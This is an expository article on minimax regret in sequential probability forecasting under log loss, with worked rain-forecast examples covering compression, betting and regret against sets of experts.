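# Minimax regret in sequential probability forecasting under log loss

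## Forecasting a sequence with probabilities and scoring it by log loss

Minimax regret measures how hard it is to forecast a sequence of events when nobody knows what process produces it. Before each event, a forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, then receives a penalty that depends on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The forecaster's regret is its total penalty minus that of the strategy in some fixed set that did best on the same sequence. Minimax regret is the smallest upper limit on regret that a forecaster can guarantee for every possible sequence. Information theorists call the task sequential probability assignment and study it because it is equivalent to compressing a file. Statisticians, machine learning researchers and theorists of gambling and investment work on the same problem.

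### The protocol

Each evening, a rain forecaster states a probability of rain for the next day, say 70%, which leaves 30% for a dry day. The next day it either rains or stays dry, and the forecaster takes the penalty. That evening, the forecaster states a new probability, using everything seen so far. *Universal Prediction*, a survey of the field by Merhav and Feder (1998), uses the same example to explain why probabilities are useful, because a forecast of 70% shows how confident the forecaster is, while "rain" alone does not.

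In general each round has m possible outcomes, and there are n rounds; n is the horizon. In round t the forecaster p chooses a list of m nonnegative numbers that sum to 1, one for each outcome. It knows the earlier outcomes y_1, ..., y_{t−1} when it chooses. Then the outcome y_t appears, and the forecaster pays the log loss

−ln p_t(y_t),

the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. How it divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes makes no difference to the loss in that round. Here are three days of rain forecasts:

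| Day | Forecast of rain | Weather | Probability of that weather | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | rain | 0.7 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 80% | dry | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| 3 | 50% | rain | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Total | | | | 2.659 |

The second day accounts for more than half of the total loss because the forecaster gave rain a high probability and the day was dry. If it had forecast a 99% chance of rain, the loss that day would have been −ln 0.01, or 4.6, and each further tenfold reduction in the probability of a dry day would have added another 2.3. A 100% forecast has zero loss if it rains and infinite loss if it doesn't, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A 0% forecast likewise has infinite loss if it rains. Once the total is infinite, later forecasts cannot reduce it, so a forecaster can have a performance guarantee only if it gives some probability to every outcome it cannot rule out.

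### Why log loss rewards honest forecasts

Some plausible scoring rules encourage a forecaster to misreport its beliefs. Under the linear score, for example, a forecaster's reward is the probability it gave to the actual weather. If it believes in rain with probability 0.7 and announces p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is largest at p = 1, so it should announce that rain is certain. *How to Judge a Weatherman?* (2005), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, makes this point against the linear score and offers log loss as the better measure.

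To see why log loss behaves differently, let q be the forecaster's actual belief about the next outcome and p the forecast it announces. The loss it expects is the sum over outcomes j of −q(j) ln p(j). Wu and Szpankowski (2024), in *Online Learning under Logarithmic Loss*, a set of lecture slides, split this into two terms:

Σ_j q(j) ln(1/q(j)) + Σ_j q(j) ln(q(j)/p(j)).

The first term is the entropy of q, which does not depend on the forecast p. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p lies from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p = q. This follows from the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which holds with equality only at x = 1. If we set x = p(j)/q(j), multiply by q(j) and sum over the outcomes with q(j) > 0, the right-hand side is at most zero. The honest forecast, p = q, therefore minimises the expected loss, and the minimum is the entropy of the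 forecaster's belief. With a belief of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.611 for announcing 0.7, 0.693 for 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9.

Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the logarithmic score to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and mention that meteorologists call it the ignorance score. The forecasting site Metaculus uses it to grade its users. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (coded 1 for rain and 0 for dry), is also strictly proper, but its penalty for a forecast that is certain and wrong is only 1. Two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, so knowing that a score rewards honesty is not enough to choose one.

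One argument for the log score is that it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reports a 1979 theorem of José Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, the log score is the only proper score for probability densities with this property, up to rescaling and terms that do not depend on the forecast. Bernardo considered the property desirable, but some atmospheric scientists disagree because they want to give credit for a near miss, such as a high probability on 21 degrees when the thermometer reads 20. Their objection has some force for temperatures sorted into bands but none for the letters of a text, where no outcome is close to another. The theorem does not help choose a score for forecasts of rain, because with two outcomes the probability of one fixes the probability of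 the other, so every score has this property.

### Total loss as the length of a file and as a gambler's wealth

The more important reason for using log loss on sequences is arithmetical. Any loss can be added up over rounds, but a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product:

total loss = −ln [p_1(y_1) × p_2(y_2) × ... × p_n(y_n)].

In the three-day example the product is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07, and −ln 0.07 is 2.659, as in the table. The product is the probability the forecaster gave, one round at a time, to the whole sequence rain, dry, rain. Two forecasters with the same product have the same total loss, even if their individual forecasts differ. This gives the total a meaning in two settings outside forecasting, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi name as the main motivation for the large literature on this loss in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006).

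The first setting is data compression. Suppose someone wants to store the weather record as a string of bits, and both the program that writes the file and the program that reads it can run the forecaster. Arithmetic coding uses the forecasts to encode the record. The writing program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the first forecast, giving rain the part from 0 to 0.7 and a dry day the rest. It rained, so the program keeps the rain part. It divides that part 80 to 20 according to the second forecast and keeps the dry piece, from 0.56 to 0.70. The third forecast halves this piece, and rain leaves the interval from 0.56 to 0.63. Its width is 0.07, the product of the three probabilities. The program then writes enough binary digits to identify a number inside the interval. The digits 1001 are enough, because every binary fraction that begins 0.1001 lies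 between 0.5625 and 0.625. The reading program repeats the divisions and recovers the weather day by day.

An interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits to specify, so the file length is about the total log loss, converted from natural units (nats) to bits by dividing by ln 2. In the example, this gives 3.84 bits, and the file has 4. Rounding up to whole bits adds only a bit or two per file, which is negligible for a long record. Conversely, any decodable code can be read as an assignment of probabilities, with shorter codewords for more likely sequences. This follows from the Kraft inequality, cited in Koolen's (2026) lecture notes *Machine Learning Theory 2026*, by which the numbers 2^(−length), summed over all the codewords of such a code, come to at most 1. The example also shows that bad forecasts lead to poor compression, since the plain record, with one bit per day for rain or dry,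 would have taken only 3 bits.

The second setting is betting. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and each day stakes all of it, dividing it between rain and dry in the proportions of the forecast. Let the bookmaker pay m times the stake on whichever outcome occurs, which is fair if all m outcomes are equally likely. The gambler's money is then multiplied by m × p_t(y_t) in round t, and after n rounds

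ln(wealth) = n ln m − total loss.

With the three forecasts above and a payout of 2 for 1, the gambler has 1.40 after the first day, 0.56 after the second and still 0.56 after the third. A gambler who stakes everything on rain loses it all if the day is dry and can never recover, which corresponds to an infinite log loss.

Real odds are seldom so simple. Different odds change a gambler's final wealth, but they don't change the ratio between the final wealth of two gamblers who bet on the same races. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* shows that the odds multiply both fortunes by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the logarithm of the ratio is exactly the difference between the two total log losses. This difference therefore determines the ratio of the gamblers' wealth whatever the odds are, while converting a single total loss into money requires knowing the odds.

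Developers minimise the same loss, called cross-entropy, when they train large language models to predict the next token, as Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025) note in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*.

### Sequences without a random source

Classical prediction theory assumes that a random process generates the outcomes. If the process is known, the best strategy is to announce its true probabilities, and the expected total loss is then the entropy of the process. A forecaster that does not know the process can try to learn it and come close to that loss. The assumption is awkward for weather. Wu and Szpankowski observe that the probability of rain is different every day and that each day supplies only one outcome, so nobody can check a 70% forecast by repeating the day.

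The individual-sequence setting does not assume that a random process generates the outcomes. The sequence y_1, ..., y_n is arbitrary and may come from coin tosses, a deterministic physical system, or an opponent who reads each forecast before picking the outcome. A guarantee must therefore hold for all m^n possible sequences. The forecasts are still probabilities, but they need not estimate frequencies. A forecast of 70% is better understood here as the gambler putting 70% of the stake on that outcome. The honesty property still holds with respect to the forecaster's beliefs, but it cannot support a guarantee for every sequence, because it concerns expected loss and the setting provides no distribution for computing an expectation.

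No strategy has a small total loss on every sequence. In each round the forecaster's m probabilities sum to 1, so at least one of them is no larger than 1/m. If the outcome with the smallest probability occurs, the loss in that round is at least ln m, and if this happens in all n rounds, the total loss is at least n ln m. Merhav and Feder describe this adversarial sequence for losses in general, with each outcome chosen to make the given predictor's loss as large as possible. Under log loss the bound is exact, because the uniform forecast, which ignores the data and gives every outcome probability 1/m, incurs a loss of ln m in every round on any sequence. The best guarantee on total loss is therefore n ln m.

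For daily rain forecasts over a year, the smallest worst-case loss is 365 ln 2, or about 253. To guarantee a loss no higher than this, the forecaster must give a 50% chance of rain every evening, whatever the climate and even after three hundred dry days in a row. Any other forecast would raise the loss on some sequence above 365 ln 2. Similarly, no lossless compressor shortens every file, and storing the data uncompressed minimizes the worst-case file length. A gambler at fair odds also cannot guarantee a profit, and can guarantee against a loss only by betting evenly on both outcomes, which keeps the gambler's wealth at the initial 1 unit.

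Worst-case total loss fails as a criterion because it is determined by sequences that are hard for everyone to predict, which hides the differences between good and bad forecasting on all the others. If the year turns out completely dry, a forecaster that gives a 1% chance of rain every evening has a total loss of about 3.7, while the uniform forecaster has its usual 253. A sensible criterion should penalize the uniform forecaster for that gap. It therefore has to compare the forecaster with other strategies, but only a limited set of them. Merhav and Feder note that for any sequence there is a perfect predictor, which happens to announce each outcome in advance and has zero log loss. If the comparison includes every conceivable strategy, the forecaster's excess loss over the best one equals its total loss, and the bound of n ln m returns.

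The solution is to fix a reference set of strategies before the first round, such as all those that announce the same probability of rain every day. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1999), in *Worst-case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors*, state the goal as losing not much more than the best strategy in the set, whatever the sequence turns out to be. The excess loss is called the regret. Scoring by regret preserves the incentive for honesty because the loss of the best reference strategy depends only on the outcomes, so subtracting it does not change which forecast minimises the expected score.

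## A prediction strategy as a chain of conditional probabilities

Regret compares strategies, and a strategy includes the forecasts that would have followed other outcomes as well as the forecasts announced. The record of the three-day example does not show what the third forecast would have been after a wet second day, but a guarantee for every sequence depends on that forecast too.

A prediction strategy is a rule that assigns a probability distribution over the m outcomes to every possible past. A past is the string of outcomes seen so far, which is empty before the first round. Here p(j | x) is the probability that strategy p gives to outcome j after past x. With horizon n, pasts have lengths from 0 to n − 1, so there are 1 + m + ... + m^(n−1) pasts. For daily forecasts of rain or no rain, that is seven pasts over three days and about 7.5 × 10^109 over a year. *Computable Randomness is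 Inherently Imprecise* (2017) describes the task as imagining in advance all the moves that reality could make and devising a forecast for each situation. A short formula or computer program can define a strategy that is too large to write out as a table.

Under this definition, the forecasts depend only on past outcomes. Letting the forecaster use its own earlier forecasts would add nothing, because those also follow from past outcomes. Vovk (2009) admits in *Prequential probability* that a definition limited to past outcomes is not fully adequate, because real meteorologists also look at data such as temperatures and winds. A later section adds such data as side information.

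### From forecasts to a joint distribution

Consider a strategy that gives rain a probability of 1/2 on the first evening and afterwards gives 0.8 to a repeat of the last day's weather. For n = 3 its forecasts form a tree. The tree splits once at the start, twice after the first day and four times after the second, and it ends in eight leaves, one for each sequence. Multiplying the probabilities along the path to a leaf gives the probability of that sequence:

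| Sequence | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Product | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain, rain, rain | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 1.139 |
| rain, rain, dry | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 2.526 |
| rain, dry, rain | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| rain, dry, dry | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 2.526 |
| dry, rain, rain | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 2.526 |
| dry, rain, dry | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 3.912 |
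| dry, dry, rain | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 2.526 |
| dry, dry, dry | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 1.139 |

The eight products sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution over whole sequences, which is called a joint distribution. The same holds for every strategy. For a sequence y = y_1, ..., y_n, define

p(y) = p(y_1) × p(y_2 | y_1) × ... × p(y_n | y_1, ..., y_{n−1}).

These products cannot be negative, and they sum to 1. The sequences can be sorted into groups of m that differ only in the last outcome. Within a group, the first n − 1 factors are the same and the last factors sum to 1, so the group's total is the product of the first n − 1 factors. In the table, for example, the top two rows sum to 0.40, which is 0.5 × 0.8. Summing over the second-to-last outcome removes another factor in the same way, and after n steps the total is 1.

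### From a joint distribution back to forecasts

The argument also works in reverse. Start with any probability distribution p over the m^n sequences, however someone arrived at it. For a past x, let p(x) be the total probability of all the sequences that begin with x, and let xj be the past x followed by outcome j. The forecast after x is then

p(j | x) = p(xj) / p(x).

Every sequence that begins with x continues with exactly one of the m outcomes, so the numerators sum to p(x) and the forecasts sum to 1. When the forecasts along a sequence y are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving p(y) divided by the probability of the empty past, which is 1.

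In the example, suppose the first day was rainy and the second dry. The two sequences that begin this way have probabilities 0.02 and 0.08, so this past has probability 0.10. The forecast of another dry day is 0.08/0.10 = 0.8, as the strategy specified. In general, p(x) equals the product of the forecasts along x by the grouping argument, so dividing p(xj) by p(x) leaves the factor p(j | x).

Koolen (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 13*, calls the two forms "two equivalent representations of the same object". As a check, both have the same number of free parameters. A strategy has m − 1 for each past, since the last probability follows from the others, and this adds up to m^n − 1 over all pasts. A distribution over m^n sequences also has m^n − 1. The equivalence also holds for continuous outcomes, such as temperatures. For these, *Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with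 Log-Loss in Exponential Families* (Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues, 2013) uses densities instead of probabilities and integrals instead of sums.

The formula is undefined if p(x) = 0. Suppose a forecaster announces a 100% chance of rain on the first evening and the day is dry. Every sequence that begins with a dry day has probability zero, so the formula for the second forecast gives 0/0. The joint distribution doesn't determine the forecast after such a past, so strategies that differ only after such pasts have the same joint distribution. Vovk notes that forecasting rules and distributions correspond one-to-one if all the probabilities are positive. For log loss the ambiguity is harmless, because the forecaster's total loss is already infinite by then. Any convention will do, such as giving every outcome probability 1/m from then on.

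### One choice instead of n

The total log loss of strategy p on the sequence y is −ln p(y), so choosing n forecasts in turn is the same as choosing one joint distribution before the game begins. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi define a prediction strategy directly as such a distribution. The forecaster can still learn during the game because the joint distribution gives a forecast for every possible past, as the table does for the strategy that expects the weather to repeat.

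In this form, a forecasting strategy divides a total probability of 1 among m^n sequences. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), a survey of a method for choosing statistical models, concludes that a good fit to some sequences means a worse fit to others. The uniform forecaster gives each of the eight three-day sequences a probability of 1/8, so its loss is 2.079 on each. The loss of the strategy in the table is 0.940 lower than that on each of the two sequences without a change of weather, 0.446 higher on each of the four with one change, and 1.833 higher on each of the two that alternate.

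The probabilities of all sequences of a given length sum to 1, which also limits how many sequences a strategy can forecast well. If a strategy's loss on a sequence is at most L, it assigns that sequence a probability of at least e^(−L), so at most e^L sequences can have a loss that small. Over a year of daily rain forecasts, a strategy can have a total loss of 100 or less on at most about 2.7 × 10^43 of the 7.5 × 10^109 possible sequences of wet and dry days.

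Under other loss functions, a strategy still has a joint distribution, but the probability it assigns to the sequence no longer determines the total loss. If the forecaster in the three-day example had given the actual outcomes probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 1 instead of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, its total log loss would have been the same, but its total Brier score would have been 0.90 instead of 0.98.

Researchers often design the joint distribution first and derive the forecasts from it. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) defines one of its forecasters this way, as the conditional probabilities implied by a distribution over whole sequences. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) analyzes a learner that predicts yes-or-no answers, starting from the fact that the learner's total log loss equals the negative log of the probability it assigns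 to the whole sequence of answers.

Deriving the forecasts can take a lot of computation. Each forecast is a ratio of two sums over possible futures, and Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014), in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, report that these sums can have up to m^(n−1) terms when computed directly. For a year of rain forecasts, that is 2^364 terms on the first evening. The equivalence guarantees that the forecasts exist but does not give a practical way to calculate them. Some joint distributions have enough structure to avoid the sums, as in the example, where the probability of a sequence depends only on how many times the weather repeats and how many times it changes.

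### Strategies that depend on the horizon

The definition fixes n in advance and allows the forecasts to depend on it. Suppose a dealer turns over a pack of n cards, half red and half black, and the forecaster gives equal probability to every order of the colours. After one red card, the probability of a second is 0 for a pack of two, 1/3 for a pack of four and 25/51 (about 0.49) for a pack of 52. Each pack size gives a valid strategy, but the forecaster must know n to make the second forecast.

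Let p^(n) be the joint distribution that a forecaster uses for horizon n. The family p^(1), p^(2), ... is consistent across horizons if, for any two horizons n < n′ and every sequence y of length n, the sequences of length n′ that begin with y have total probability p^(n)(y) under p^(n′). Equivalently, the forecast after any past of positive probability is the same at every horizon. The card forecaster is not consistent, because the probability that the first two cards are red is 0 with the pack of two but 1/6 with the pack of four. The strategy of expecting the weather to repeat is consistent, since its forecasts do not depend on n.

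A consistent family is a single strategy that can run for any number of rounds. For binary outcomes, Vovk states that a rule giving a forecast after every finite past determines a unique probability distribution over infinite sequences. If the family is not consistent, a forecaster can still stop early, because summing out the later rounds of p^(n′) always leaves a valid strategy for the shorter game. But that strategy will usually differ from the one the forecaster would have chosen for the shorter game, and continuing past the planned end requires forecasts that p^(n′) does not contain. Consistency is desirable, but the definition of a strategy does not require it, and the minimax strategy usually lacks it.

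### Outcomes that react to the forecasts

In Vovk's protocol, the player called Reality sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Against a fixed strategy, this gives Reality no advantage over an opponent who must write down the whole sequence in advance. The first forecast is the same in every game, so Reality's rule for reacting to forecasts determines the first outcome. That outcome determines the second forecast, and so on. The strategy and the rule together produce one sequence y, and the loss is −ln p(y), the same as if Reality had chosen y before the game.

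An opponent who always chooses the less likely outcome, or rain if the two are equally likely, produces rain, dry, rain against the strategy in the table, for a loss of 3.912. No sequence has a higher loss, and the envelope could have contained this one. An opponent who also tosses coins produces a random sequence, whose expected loss is an average of the losses in the table and so cannot exceed the largest of them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes the general point that it does not matter whether the adversary adapts to a deterministic algorithm, since the adversary already knows what the algorithm will do on any input.

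Under log loss, the forecaster never gains by tossing a coin between two strategies, p and q, to hide its plans. On a sequence y, the expected loss is the average of −ln p(y) and −ln q(y), which is never less than −ln of the average of p(y) and q(y). The forecaster can achieve this lower bound without a coin by using the joint distribution (p + q)/2.

The conclusion carries over to regret because the experts are also strategies, so their losses depend only on y. When forecasts influence events, regret still uses the expert's loss on the outcomes that actually occurred, even if the expert's forecasts might have led to different ones. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers to another road, and the expert is then scored on the resulting traffic. The conclusion holds only if the source chooses just the outcomes, since a source that also chooses the side information can gain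 by reacting.

### Different reasoning, same strategy

One forecaster adds one imaginary rainy day and one imaginary dry day to the record of past days and uses the resulting frequency of rain as its forecast. After k rainy days out of t − 1, it forecasts (k + 1)/(t + 1), a formula known as Laplace's rule. A second forecaster takes the uniform average of the joint distributions of all constant experts, each of which gives the same probability of rain every day, from 0 to 1 inclusive. A third gives equal probability to each possible number of rainy days, from 0 to n, and then divides that probability equally among the orders in which they could fall.

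All three descriptions give the sequence rain, rain, dry a probability of 1/12. The first multiplies 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, the second integrates q²(1 − q) over q from 0 to 1, and the third divides 1/4 equally among the three orders that have two rainy days. They agree on every other sequence too, at every horizon, so by the definition they are one strategy. Koolen's slides give the match between Laplace's rule and the uniform average. The third description mentions n, but the forecasts do not depend on it, so whether a strategy is consistent across horizons depends on its distributions, not on how it is described.

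The statistician A. P. Dawid took a similar view of forecasting systems. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) explains that these systems can take any form, from a full joint distribution to an ad hoc way of combining experts, and that in Dawid's view only their success on the actual observations should count. Log loss on the observed sequence is consistent with this principle, but a worst-case guarantee is not, because it also depends on forecasts for pasts that never occur. Suppose a forecaster follows the strategy in the table until the first dry day and gives 50% from then on. After three rainy days, its forecasts and its loss of 1.139 are the same as the original's, but its largest possible loss is 2.996, compared with 3.912 for the original.

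## The reference set of experts and regret against its best member

Whether a loss of 2.996 over three days is good depends on what other strategies would have lost on the same weather. Regret compares that loss with the losses of the strategies in the fixed reference set, F. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call these strategies experts, though they need not be people or forecast well. Like any strategy, an expert f has forecasts f(j | x) and a joint distribution f(y).

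The forecaster knows every expert's rule, so it can work out what any expert would forecast after any sequence of outcomes. Koolen calls such experts simulatable. In *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, Koolen and de Rooij (2013) instead treat experts as black boxes whose forecasts arrive one round at a time, and note that a black box could contain a psychic with access to future data. When the rules are known in advance, an expert can come closest to this by committing to one particular sequence before the first round and happening to be right.

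### Kinds of expert

The simplest expert set is a finite list, such as three forecasting programs. The set of constant experts is infinite, but with two outcomes a single number q describes each member, where expert q always gives rain the probability q. With m outcomes, a constant expert is a list of m probabilities that sum to 1. Other experts change their forecasts with the date but ignore the weather. For the start of a rainy season, for example, the set could contain all such experts whose probability of rain never falls from one day to the next.

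A Markov expert of order k uses only the last k outcomes. For rain and k = 2, it is a table with four entries, one for each combination of the last two days. For general k, the table has 2^k entries. The first k rounds need a convention, such as inventing k outcomes before the start. Koolen also describes context trees, which use a varying number of past days. Such an expert might use only yesterday's weather if yesterday was wet, but also use the day before if yesterday was dry.

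Experts can also use the whole past. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give an example with a fading memory. Let y_i be 1 if day i was rainy and 0 if it was dry. From the third day on, the expert with parameter a, a number from 0 to 1, gives rain on day t the probability

(1/(t − 1)) Σ_{i<t} y_i [1 + a(2i − t)/(t − 2)].

With a = 0 this is the proportion of rainy days so far, and a larger a gives more weight to recent days. After dry, dry, rain, the forecast is 1/3 for a = 0 and 2/3 for a = 1. If it has rained every day so far, all these experts give rain a probability of 1, so each would incur an infinite loss on the first dry day. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use a version that avoids this by keeping each forecast between a small number δ and 1 − δ.

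Liu, Attias and Roy observe in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (2024) that much of the recent literature allows only non-sequential experts, whose forecasts depend on the current round's side information but not on earlier outcomes. Without side information, such an expert is a constant expert, which makes the same forecast every round. The paper's results cover experts whose forecasts can depend on the whole past.

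### A yardstick, not a hypothesis

To a statistician, the constant experts look like a model in which it rains each day with the same probability, independently of other days. Using them as an expert set doesn't require assuming that this model is true. Koolen and de Rooij use the formulas of Bayesian statistics but make no assumptions about how the data arise. We can calculate an expert's loss on any record, including one that the expert describes badly. If dry and rainy days alternate strictly for a year, the days are not independent, but there is still a best constant expert, which gives rain a probability of about 1/2 and loses about ln 2 a day. A forecaster with low regret on that record has done about as well as this expert, so the forecasts are still poor.

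The forecaster does not have to choose its strategy from F, because F serves only for comparison. This freedom can greatly reduce its worst-case regret. A forecaster limited to constant experts would have to choose one probability of rain for the whole year. If it chose 1/2 or less and it rained every day, its loss would be at least 365 ln 2, or about 253, while the expert q = 1 would lose nothing. If it chose more than 1/2, its regret would be at least as large in a year without rain. Laplace's rule is not a constant expert, since it changes its forecasts with the record, and its regret is at most ln 366, or about 5.9, on every sequence.

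Koolen notes that the learner's forecasts are typically "improper", meaning that they lie outside the set. In one well-studied problem, each expert applies the logistic function to a weighted sum of d measurements to get a probability. The vector of weights has length at most B. For this set, *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) compares two standard methods that choose a member of the set in each round, with regret bounds of order B√n and d e^B ln n, to a forecaster that may leave the set, with a bound of order d ln(Bn). For B = 10, the factor e^B is about 22,000. For finite sets, *Logistic Regression* (2018) describes an improper forecaster that reweights the experts after every round and has a regret bound that does not grow with n.

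### The best expert in hindsight

An expert's total loss on y is −ln f(y), so the expert with the smallest loss is the one that gives y the largest probability. Statisticians call it the maximum-likelihood member of F. Let

M(y) = max over f in F of f(y)

be the hindsight likelihood of y. The best expert's total loss is −ln M(y), and the forecaster's is −ln p(y). The regret of p on y is the difference:

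regret = −ln p(y) + ln M(y) = ln [M(y)/p(y)].

Among constant experts, the best member forecasts the observed frequency of rainy days. The expert q gives a sequence with k rainy days the probability q^k (1 − q)^(n−k). The logarithm of this probability is k ln q + (n − k) ln(1 − q), and its derivative, k/q − (n − k)/(1 − q), is zero at q = k/n. If k is 0 or n, the best expert is q = 0 or q = 1, which gives the sequence a probability of 1.

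An infinite set may have no best expert for a given sequence. If F contained only the constant experts with q strictly between 0 and 1, every expert would give a dry spell a lower probability than an expert with a smaller q. M(y) would then be 1, the limit of these probabilities as q approaches 0. Every expert may also give a sequence probability 0. Then M(y) = 0 and all the experts have infinite loss, so a forecaster with finite loss has a regret of minus infinity.

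The best expert can usually be identified only at the end. After one dry day the best constant expert is q = 0, and after a rainy second day it is q = 1/2. M is therefore not a strategy that someone could have followed. Its values over all sequences usually sum to more than 1 because different sequences have different best experts, whereas the probabilities of any one strategy sum to 1.

### An example with four rounds

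Write 0 for a dry day and 1 for a rainy one, and let F be the set of all constant experts. The forecaster expects the weather to change. It gives rain a probability of 1/2 on the first day and afterwards gives 0.9 to a change from the day before. Its probability for a four-day sequence depends on the number of changes, while the best constant expert depends on the number of rainy days. The 16 sequences fall into six groups:

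| Sequences | Best q | M(y) | p(y) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000, 1111 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.0005 | 7.601 |
| 0001, 1000, 0111, 1110 | 1/4 or 3/4 | 0.1055 | 0.0045 | 3.154 |
| 0011, 1100 | 1/2 | 0.0625 | 0.0045 | 2.631 |
| 0010, 0100, 1011, 1101 | 1/4 or 3/4 | 0.1055 | 0.0405 | 0.957 |
| 0110, 1001 | 1/2 | 0.0625 | 0.0405 | 0.434 |
| 0101, 1010 | 1/2 | 0.0625 | 0.3645 | −1.763 |

On 0101 the regret is negative, because the forecaster beat every constant expert. It gave the sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.3645, for a loss of 1.009. A constant expert can't exploit the alternation, so even the best one has a loss of 4 ln 2, or 2.773. A gambler who bet according to the forecaster's probabilities would finish with 5.8 times as much money as one who followed the best constant expert.

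On the sequence 0000, the forecaster expected a change three times and was wrong each time. It gave the sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.0005, while the expert q = 0 gave it probability 1, so the regret is ln 2000, or 7.601. The same gambler would finish with 1/2000 as much money as that expert.

The worst-case regret of a strategy is its largest regret on any sequence:

R_n(p, F) = max over y of ln [M(y)/p(y)].

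In the example, the worst-case regret is 7.601. The uniform forecaster, which gives every four-day sequence a probability of 1/16, has a worst-case regret of 2.773, which occurs on 0000 and 1111. It is much better by this measure, although it does worse on 0101. Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any strategy can achieve.

### Why worst-case regret is never negative

A forecaster p can beat the best expert on some sequences but not on all of them. For any expert f in F, the probabilities of the sequences with f(y) > 0 sum to 1 under f and to at most 1 under p. So at least one of these sequences has p(y) ≤ f(y). Since f(y) ≤ M(y), the regret on that sequence, ln(M(y)/p(y)), is at least 0.

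The same comparison of sums shows when the worst-case regret can be zero. If p has zero worst-case regret, then p(y) ≥ M(y) ≥ f(y) for every sequence y and every expert f. Since p and f both sum to 1, p must equal every f, so F contains only one joint distribution. Every forecaster therefore has positive regret on some sequence if F contains two experts whose joint distributions differ.

In the example, the forecaster puts a total probability of 0.729 on 0101 and 1010, while no constant expert gives either sequence more than 0.0625. The other 14 sequences share the remaining 0.271, and the forecaster's regret is positive on all of them.

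### Total loss, a named expert and the best choice in each round

The forecaster's total loss equals the best expert's loss plus the regret. On 0000 the best constant expert loses nothing, so the forecaster's loss and regret are both 7.601. On 0101 the uniform forecaster has a loss of 2.773 but zero regret, because it is the best constant expert for that sequence. A forecaster can thus have low regret and a high loss if every expert has a high loss on the sequence.

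Regret can also be measured against one expert chosen before the game. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines the regret of one predictor relative to another as the difference between their losses, which is ln [f(y)/p(y)] in the notation used here. On 0000, the forecaster in the example has a regret of 4.828 against the expert q = 1/2 and 7.601 against q = 0. Regret against the set is the largest of these figures. If the set is infinite, a forecaster can have a finite regret bound against each expert but no single bound that holds against all of them.

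Standard regret compares the forecaster with the single expert that does best over all n rounds. A more demanding comparison would allow a different expert in each round, chosen in hindsight. Suppose F has two constant experts, with q = 0.3 and q = 0.6. On 0101 the better single expert is q = 0.6, which gives the sequence a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0576, for a loss of 2.854. Choosing the better expert each day would mean using q = 0.3 on dry days and q = 0.6 on rainy ones, for a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.1764 and a loss of 1.735. If F contains all the constant experts, the better choice each day is q = 0 or q = 1, whichever matches the outcome, so the loss is zero on every sequence.

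### How the choice of F sets the number

Adding experts to a set can raise M(y) but not lower it, so the regret of a given strategy on a given sequence either rises or stays the same. The forecaster that expects changes has a loss of 1.009 on 0101 whichever expert set is used. Its regret on that sequence is −1.763 against the constant experts. If F also includes the Markov experts of order 1 that start from 1/2, one of them gives every change a probability of 1, so M(y) rises to 0.5 and the regret rises to 0.316. A regret figure is therefore meaningful only relative to its expert set, and a lower figure against a smaller set does not show better forecasting.

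If F has a single member, the forecaster can copy it, so the minimax regret is 0. This holds even if the expert forecasts badly, for example by giving rain a 1% chance every day in a wet climate.

If F contains every strategy, M(y) is 1 for every y. The best expert then has zero loss, so regret equals total loss and the best guarantee is again n ln m. A finite list of m^n experts, each committed to a different sequence, gives the same result. For four days of rain or no rain, that is 16 experts. Koolen warns that minimax regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if the set is too large, in which case the forecaster's excess loss per round does not shrink as the game gets longer.

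Listing the same expert twice does not change the minimax regret. In the question-and-answer setting of *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*, candidates that differ only on questions nobody asks count as one expert, so a set can have fewer distinct experts than listed candidates.

### Averaging experts and switching between them

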